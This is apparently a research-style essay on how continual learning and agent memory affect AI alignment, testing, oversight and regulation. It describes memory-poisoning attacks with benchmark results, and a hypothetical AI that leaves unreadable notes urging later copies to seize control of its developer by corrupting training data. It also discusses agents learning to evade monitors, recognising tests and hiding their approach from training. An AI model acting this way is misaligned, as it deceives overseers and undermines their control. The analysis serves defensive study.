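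Reflection could lead a model to systematize its values, which Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* defines as learning to treat earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists changed their beliefs in a similar way when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's main example for values is utilitarianism. A person starts with ordinary moral intuitions and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions but overrides others.

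A simpler set of values gives clear answers where the old ones conflict. But an agent judges a new value by the values it already holds, so a drastic change will look wrong to it. Ngo calls this resistance "conservatism". The table gives some of his examples of how an AI might simplify what it learned in training.

| Values from training | Possible simpler value |
|---|---|
| Emotional connection with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
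| Curiosity, access to tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordination with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what people would want in an ideal setting |

Ngo doesn't think systematization is always bad, but he finds it hard to predict or detect. He also gives reasons to expect less of it in AI than in people. People mostly systematize their morality, and hardly ever preferences such as their taste in food. Artificial networks also have more room and more data than brains, so they have less need to simplify. Values can also become narrower. If an AI that values resources in general is trained where money is the only resource, it may come to value only money.

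An agent might not examine its final aims at all. The invoicing assistant has good reason to ask whether a letter or a phone call works better, but it can do its job without asking whether customers ought to pay. Developers can also train an agent not to question its instructions.

A model's goals might change during a long job partly because methods and aims are hard to separate. For example, moving invoices to new tables serves some further purpose, and a good assistant should notice if the move no longer serves it. An agent that often asks why it is pursuing a subgoal might ask the same about its main instruction, especially when two instructions conflict. This makes it plausible that an agent would reflect on its final aims, but it doesn't show that those aims would change. People often live with conflicting values and act on whichever feels stronger at the moment. Many who call themselves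 utilitarians don't act much like utilitarians, and an agent could likewise write a principle in its notes without changing its behaviour.

Researchers could test this by putting conclusions of this kind in agents' notes and measuring how the agents then behave. Herd points out that this work can start before agents become more competent.

### How values could spread between copies

If copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's conclusions can reach all the others. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that some values are much more likely than others to spread this way. Most copies may care only about their current task, which gives them no particular reason to influence what later copies value. Copies that want long-term influence may be rare at first, but they are the most likely to write notes that pass on their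 values, because later copies that share those values can continue their efforts. Mallen adds that many of the values that lead a copy to seek long-term influence are dangerous.

In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it takes some minor action within a single session, but occasionally it leaves a note that people can't read, urging later copies to do more for AI welfare. This concern for AI welfare could eventually grow strong enough to motivate an attempt to take control of the company, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data of future models. Mallen allows that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

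Whether a value spreads depends on how many new sessions pick it up from each session that has it. If the average is 1.5, a single session leads to about 58 in the tenth generation, but at 0.5 the value soon dies out. Nobody can estimate this average yet because, as Mallen says, there are no clear examples of such spread.

In the closest observed cases, people do the copying. Adele Lopez has described chat personas that persuade users to start the same persona in new chats, share prompts that bring it out, and post descriptions of it online. These personas tend to value their own survival or replication, which fits Mallen's argument. But they rely on willing users, so they don't show what happens when agents write to a shared memory at work.

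The best reply, from a discussion under *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* on the Alignment Forum, is that training before release already selects among behaviours much more intensely than a memory system selects among notes. If training hasn't produced an AI that seeks power, the milder selection during use is unlikely to produce one. The first faults to spread should be those already familiar from training, such as sloppy work or cheating to get a good score. Strategies that take a long time to work are also at a disadvantage. If it takes six months to find out whether a note has helped, there are only two rounds of selection in a year, and notes that show results sooner will have spread in the meantime. When the model's weights are frozen, a note that encourages bad behaviour also has to overcome the developer's training.

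A counterargument in the same discussion is that very little a model does in a training exercise matters once the exercise is over, whereas in deployment its project continues and later copies can help or hinder it. Suppose an agent is making slow but real progress on a safety problem and realises that the next update will favour copies that cheat. It might hide its real approach from the training process so that its successors can continue the project. Long-term aims could therefore arise more naturally in deployment than in training.

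The sceptical reply seems the stronger of the two when memories are readable text notes. It is weaker for memories that people can't read, and weaker still if copies share weight updates, because those updates could change the model itself, while notes affect its behaviour only if it acts on them.

### Planted memories

An outsider can also deliberately change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the assistant reads an email in which the outsider falsely claims that the company wants copies of its invoices sent to another address. Without memory, the assistant might leak one invoice, but if it stores the claim as a preference, it might leak every later invoice too, even after the email has left its context.

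*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such material lasts. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through series of 3 to 35 sessions in one of four areas, such as banking or travel. One tool result in the first session contained a planted instruction, and nothing was planted later. The researchers tested five memory systems with this text and with a stronger version, which a language model had refined over several rounds for each system. The table gives percentages. The columns from "Stored" to "Series affected" are for the ordinary text. A series counts as affected if the agent carried out the planted instruction in at least one later session.

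| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Later sessions affected | Series affected | Series affected, stronger text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

Four of the systems stored the planted material almost every time, so they differed mainly in what happened later. Graphiti, for example, keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which often left out the instruction. Even when a system retrieved the material, the agent usually ignored it. It acted on the ordinary text in about a quarter of those sessions with four of the systems, and in 14% with Mem0.

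In longer series of up to 60 sessions, which mixed all four areas, the effect faded with time in every system but Letta. With Letta, the agent still followed the instruction in about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta always keeps part of its memory in the context. The effect was somewhat weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, since the planted material had to compete with them for retrieval. Letta's rate then fell to zero, and no system's rate exceeded 5.3%. Low rates per session can still add up, and with Memora the instruction affected at least one later session in 45% of these series.

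Planted material also spread within the memory. An agent that followed the planted instruction might record what it had done, and the record then served as a precedent. With the ordinary text, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted material got at least some of it from entries that the system had written or changed after the first session. Deleting the original entry would not have removed the material in those entries.

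Commercial assistants can also be manipulated through their memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about a user, and that these facts could influence later conversations. Yang and colleagues also cite a Microsoft report from February 2026 on people who manipulate AI memory for profit.

Research on defences has lagged behind research on attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defence as an emerging area with little dedicated work, and Yang and colleagues leave a systematic test of defences to future research. Some attacks are easy to stop. One earlier method had to store the same text hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would defeat it. Warnings in the prompt are less dependable. *Hidden in Memory* found that their effect varied between models and attacks.

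*Hidden in Memory* reports a more promising result from small classifiers trained on the vectors inside a model. They separated planted from ordinary material with a score of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That may still be too inaccurate for a large memory store. If one note in 10,000 is hostile and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises about 500 false alarms for each hostile note. The classifiers also worked less well when transferred from one model to another.

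### Keeping an agent's values stable

Character training before release, which tries to give a model stable values and a stable manner, might make drift less likely. A model with deeply held good values would be harder to corrupt with a bad reward, and more likely to reach conclusions its developers accept when it reflects. But even training on harmless data can weaken safety, so an agent whose weights keep changing might need character training repeatedly.

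Chan argues that repeating the full safety training after every update would be far too expensive. A small amount each day would be affordable, and a company that already tests and releases new versions several times a day could add it to that routine. The evidence so far is discouraging, though it comes from one small model. After Absolute Zero had made that model less safe, Shao and colleagues gave it a brief course of safety training. Its score for safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before Absolute Zero.

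Chan suggests another approach, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's description of a person's beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes beliefs at the edge but hardly changes those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. An AI could keep its basic values in a protected centre and let its knowledge of customers and databases change freely. Nobody yet knows how to build this division into a neural network reliably. In a system with text notes, a read-only file of principles is a crude version of the division, though other notes can still change how the model applies those principles.

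Checking what an agent stores has reduced unsafe behaviour more than general warnings have. In Xie and colleagues' test, a safety instruction lowered unsafe answers to questions from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round, but it barely helped on tasks with tools. When Xie and colleagues let the agent correct its own memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers to questions fell from 67% to 19%, and its unsafe conduct on tasks with tools fell from 74.7% to 54.2%. The larger drop on questions may be partly due to a web search tool, which the agent had only for that part of the test. Agents can also fail to recognise bad memories, and most models became worse at spotting them in later rounds.

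Keeping memory stores separate limits how far a problem can spread. If each customer has a separate store, material planted through one customer's email can't reach the others. For values that spread between copies, Mallen recommends several independent stores, some copies without any memory, and regular resets. A reset works because the developer still has the original model, which behaved well at the start. These measures also reduce capability. The more strictly a company separates its copies, the less it gains from pooling what they learn, and a reset deletes good lessons along with bad ones.

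### What memory could do for alignment

Memory can also help keep an agent behaving as people want. If the company discovers the assistant's empty threats, it can save a correction that the assistant will read in every later session. Without memory, the assistant could start making threats again in its next session, and the developer might not fix the habit until the next model. Training on mistakes found in use would fix them more thoroughly, if developers can make such training safe.

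Memory would also allow an agent to keep promises and check whether others have kept their promises to it. Suppose an agent objects to part of a task, and the company agrees to review the objection if the agent finishes the rest. With a record of the agreement, the agent could check the next week whether the review had taken place. That might give it a reason to raise objections openly instead of acting on them in secret.

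What an agent chooses to store may also show what it treats as important. Notes could be harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire, because the agent later has to work without anything it leaves out. But an agent that knows people read its notes could write them partly for those readers. Readable records have already helped diagnose a failure. Shao and colleagues could trace their service agent's collapse to a single refund because they had logs of what it had experienced.

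A record could also make an agent's explanations of its own conduct more reliable. Some services remove a model's written reasoning from the context once it has answered, so if someone later asks why it threatened a customer, it has to reconstruct a reason. An honest agent with that reasoning in its memory could report what it had considered.

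## Can a system that keeps learning still be tested and supervised?

Suppose a developer tests the invoicing assistant in January. In 500 trial letters to customers who owe money, it never makes a threat the company won't carry out, and it refuses every request for harmful code. After its release, it keeps learning from each day's work. By April it has had 90 updates and has learned that empty threats get invoices paid. The test report is still accurate for the January model, but customers are now dealing with the updated one.

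If a model's weights are frozen, a test result holds until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show how continued learning can make test results out of date, even without an attacker. CodeBot becomes better at breaking into systems by talking to security researchers doing legitimate work. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less. It may also come to recognise the formal, systematic style of a test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

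Small risks also add up. If each daily update has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault that the January tests would have caught, the chance of at least one such fault by April is 60%.

### The last-mover advantage

Developers now train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and then test the result. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights afterwards. Some AI safety researchers call this the last-mover advantage. Developers lose it when a model keeps learning during use, because that learning happens after the safety training and testing.

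Learning during use weakens one safeguard, the removal of dangerous material from training data. In 2025 O'Brien and others filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text they used to train models. The models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text far better than models with other safeguards did. But they could still use such information when it was in their context. A model that learns during use could come across the missing material while working and retain it. A malicious user could also supply the material over several weeks in pieces that each look harmless, whereas a company that offers custom training today can check the whole dataset before training starts.

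Behavioural testing also gets harder, even if the weights stay frozen and only the notes grow. By April the assistant's behaviour depends on three months of memory. A tester could generate an artificial memory of the same size, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out that imitating the chains of cause and effect in a real one would be much harder. Suppose the assistant gave a customer extra time in February, the customer told another firm, and in April that firm asks for the same treatment. To reproduce this, the tester has to simulate people who respond to what the assistant did weeks earlier, and then to what it does next.

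There may also be many systems to test. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, accept that nobody can fully test every version of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Before release, many copies would work through long simulated careers with ordinary users, hostile users and tasks the copies choose themselves. At intervals, the testers would switch off learning and measure each copy's abilities and habits. They would then train a second program on these records to predict how a released system will change, so that the developer could intervene early.

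This might fail because small differences can grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasting. If a tiny difference between two copies' memories doubled every week, it would be about 4,000 times larger after 12 weeks, and a forecast that far ahead would be worthless. The simulated copies might also all settle into good habits while a rare sequence of events, which the simulation never produced, leads to bad ones. Even many good simulated paths can't rule out such a danger, though a single bad one would prove it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the seriousness of these problems is an empirical question, which testers can start answering with the memory systems people already use.

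### Notes, adapters and opaque memory

How much of this matters depends heavily on where the system stores what it learns. The table compares text notes, adapters (small sets of added weights) and opaque internal memory, such as a network that changes as the model reads.

| | Text notes | Adapter | Opaque internal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read it? | Yes, though a large store takes too long | No, they can only test its effects | No |
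| Can they limit it? | They can cap its size and topics, but one sentence can change a lot | They can cap its size, but not easily its effects | They can cap its size, but not easily its effects |
| Can they reverse it? | Yes, if they find every copy | They can remove the whole adapter, but hardly a single lesson | Only by restoring a saved copy or resetting it |
| Can they trace its source? | Yes, if the software records the session | To a batch of training data, if someone kept it | Rarely, since any part of the text may have changed it |

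Text has the advantage on every row, but reading it has limits. A full Anthropic memory store holds about 50 million tokens, which would take a person about 2,500 hours to read, more than a working year. In practice, another model would have to do most of the reading. A reader can also miss the danger in notes that look harmless. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after writing itself ordinary advice on fixing bugs.

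Developers can measure a note's effect as well as read it. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compared an agent's complete memory with a version missing one note. It froze the memory after the first 30 of 40 database tasks and used the last ten to test whether the note helped or harmed. The test is fair because the note can't contain anything from the tasks used to judge it. But checking all 2,000 notes in a full store on ten tasks each would take 20,000 runs, even without repeating any. It would also miss a harmful note that has a duplicate, because the agent would behave just as badly with the remaining copy.

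Knowing where a note came from doesn't establish that it is true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that no current memory store separates validated lessons from lucky ones, and that an agent reusing a lesson implicitly assumes the old conditions still hold. The first claim is slightly too strong, since TEPA, for example, counts how often a stored choice has worked and failed. But a count doesn't record why the choice worked, which someone would need to know before relying on it in a new situation.

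Text is also the easiest form of memory to copy. An agent with access to its own files could copy them to another computer, start a second agent that reads them, and pass on everything it has learned without stealing any weights. A planted instruction could spread the same way. An opaque memory usually works only with the model it was made for, which slows its spread. On balance, that advantage doesn't justify giving up readable memory, because nobody can check what an opaque memory shared by thousands of copies is spreading.

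*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, similarly argues that today's systems are easier to supervise because they store memories and communicate in text. Memories made of vectors, or weights that keep changing between sessions, could make supervision harder.

### Looking inside the model

If people can't read the memory, they might still be able to examine how the model uses it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after each update. For example, if researchers knew of 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check them after every update without trying thousands of prompts. It might find damage to those features before the model's behaviour changed. But most methods for finding such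 features assume that the model stays the same.

Another approach translates a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it works, into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with two parts. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so. If CodeBot learned to do the same, its later test results would be misleading.

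However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Both parts also start as copies of the model they describe, so a model that kept learning could become less and less like the one its translator was trained on. The developer would probably have to retrain the translator from time to time.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That leaves less for a monitor of written reasoning to catch, and the activation-based tools may not be ready to catch the rest. Taylor and colleagues judged in May that simple activation-based tools were starting to enter production, but that more advanced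 ones were still experimental and not mature enough for broad safety-critical use. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Learning also makes an agent harder to monitor. Developers can have a weaker but trusted model check an agent's actions and block suspicious ones. If the agent can learn from which actions get through, it learns a little from each block about how to avoid the monitor. Developers therefore have to keep the monitor's decisions out of whatever the agent learns from, which is harder if the agent chooses what to remember.

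### Remedies and what they cost

Retesting at regular intervals is the most obvious remedy, but the results can lag behind the model. If a full set of tests takes two weeks and the model updates daily, the results describe a version that is 14 updates old. Chan argues that current tests are too expensive to run continually and suggests adding cheaper ones that check whether behaviour stays consistent. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws have changed. Similarly, the assistant should describe the company's legal plans identically to two customers in the same position. An assistant that threatened both customers would still pass, so these checks can only supplement the full tests.

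Repeating a test can also make its results less reliable. Chan warns that a model may adapt to tests it meets repeatedly, especially if the results feed into its learning. Testing a separate copy with learning switched off prevents the model from learning directly from the test. But a developer who keeps only the versions that pass is still selecting for whatever makes a version pass, which may not be good behaviour.

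A limit on drift would trigger new tests, or stop learning, once the system had moved too far from the version that passed. One possible measure is

drift = average over test prompts x of KL(Pₜ(· | x) ‖ P₀(· | x))

P₀ gives the January model's probabilities for each possible reply to prompt x, and Pₜ gives the current model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch used in context distillation. The current model has to be compared with the January model rather than the previous day's, because otherwise 90 small daily changes could add up to a large one without any of them exceeding the limit.

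Average drift can hide a dangerous change. If the two models respond identically to 9,999 prompts and differ by 5 on the last one, the average is only 0.0005, even if that prompt asks for help with a weapon. Learning MySQL, on the other hand, would raise the average by changing many replies for good reasons. A stricter version lets the updated model write each reply but switches to the January model once the reply has drifted too far. This keeps the system near its tested behaviour, but it discards lessons where they would change the reply most.

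Saved versions let a developer return to an earlier model. A single shared model needs relatively little storage for this. At Cursor's pace of an update every five hours, a year of full copies of a 70-billion-weight model would take up about 245 TB. For a million users with a 20 MB adapter each, a year of daily copies would take up 7,300 TB. Going back also discards the good lessons learned since, and the developer has to know which version was the last good one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the more basic objection that rollbacks may not help with agents that take irreversible actions. If the assistant has frightened a customer into paying money they didn't owe, restoring earlier weights won't return it.

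Filters work earlier, by controlling what the system may learn. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends giving stored memories a limited scope, a label showing how far to trust their source, and an expiry date, and reviewing anything before it becomes permanent. A filter can examine what an agent retained if the memories are text notes, but with weight updates it can examine only the material the agent learned from, which may not reveal the lesson. For example, no single paid invoice shows that the assistant is learning to make threats. A filter strict enough to stop CodeBot from learning about break-ins would also stop it from learning to help the security researchers who taught it.

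The developer can also delay updates. Software could hold back each one until a monitor has approved the output it came from, so the model never learns from blocked actions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatically pausing or reversing learning when the system's path becomes hard to predict. A delay makes the product slower to learn and makes the data less useful for Cursor's kind of training. Waiting a week also doesn't help if complaints about false threats take two months to arrive.

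These measures cover some of one another's gaps. For example, a drift limit can catch a broad change between tests, and the developer can then restore a saved version. All of these measures are much easier to apply when the system stores what it learns in notes rather than in its weights.

### What the law counts as a change

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that may change after release. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The think tank TRENDS notes that the Act also devotes a chapter to monitoring after release, reporting serious incidents and market surveillance.

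The Act is most specific about "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 excludes from this category any changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A bank's supplier could state at the outset that its system will adjust to new repayment data within certain limits. If the system went beyond those limits in a way that affected its compliance, it would need a new assessment. Article 15 also requires the design to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a system that rejects everyone from one district receives no data on which of them would have repaid.

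This approach is sensible for a system with a narrow job, but it suits a general-purpose assistant less well because nobody can list in advance what the assistant will learn from a thousand employers. Someone also has to notice when the system crosses a limit, so the rule depends on the same measurements of drift that researchers are still developing.

The Act has separate rules for the large models behind chat assistants. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce those risks, and the Act's preamble says they should do this continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. In principle, that covers a changing model, but the Act doesn't specify how many updates may pass before the provider must repeat an evaluation.

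California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase. Each of the assistant's 90 updates might be too small to qualify, even though the April model differs substantially from the January one. A federal law requiring approval before release would raise the same question. Congress would have to decide whether to count each update separately or the total change since the last approval, and only counting the total would work for a model that learns daily.

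SB 53 also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models and to file summaries every quarter, as Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* explains. This requirement could matter more than the rules on release, because a company worried about a model that learns without limits might keep it for its own research and sell only tested snapshots. The public would then never use the fastest-changing system.

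### Regular inspections, or rules now?

Patel sees daily learning as a reason not to lock in AI regulation yet. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he points out that many proposals for regulating AI rely on checks between training and release. If a model changes every day in response to millions of sessions, a check at that point no longer has special importance. If governments want safety evaluations at all, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections. He argues that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in ten, so a law passed now could entrench an outdated approach.

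He is right about the single checkpoint, but his inspections also leave a gap, whose size depends on how often the model changes. At one update every five hours, the model changes 144 times in a 30-day month and 432 times in a 90-day quarter. If faults appear at random times and an inspection always finds them, a fault goes undetected for an average of 15 days with monthly inspections and 45 with quarterly ones. That may be acceptable for a habit of writing rude emails, but it is a long time for a model that has learned to help people break into computers. A drift limit that triggers an extra inspection would therefore be a useful addition.

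One argument for acting earlier is that preparation takes a long time. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after release were still at an early stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the theory behind drift limits and triggers for retesting is also at an early stage. In January 2026, it believed that continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for leading models, which left time to build these tools. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. If that is right, waiting for the finished technology means starting this work after millions of people depend on the technology.

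Early choices may also be hard to undo. Once companies have built products, debugging methods and ways of sharing work around text notes, an opaque memory has to perform much better to justify switching. If opaque memory became standard first, text notes would face the same barrier. Competition could push companies toward opaque memory. If someone released an open model that learned without limits and clearly outperformed the cautious ones, companies that had planned to keep their updates readable would be under pressure to follow.

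Patel's objection to fixed rules still stands, since a law could easily pick the wrong test or the wrong kind of memory. But some duties depend very little on the system's design. A law could require a developer to keep a log of updates, be able to restore last month's version, report how much the system has changed since its last full test, and give inspectors access to the current version. Inspectors would need most of that anyway. A company whose system stores its memory as text notes could comply cheaply, while one whose system has memory that nobody can read or reverse would have to spend a lot more or change its design.
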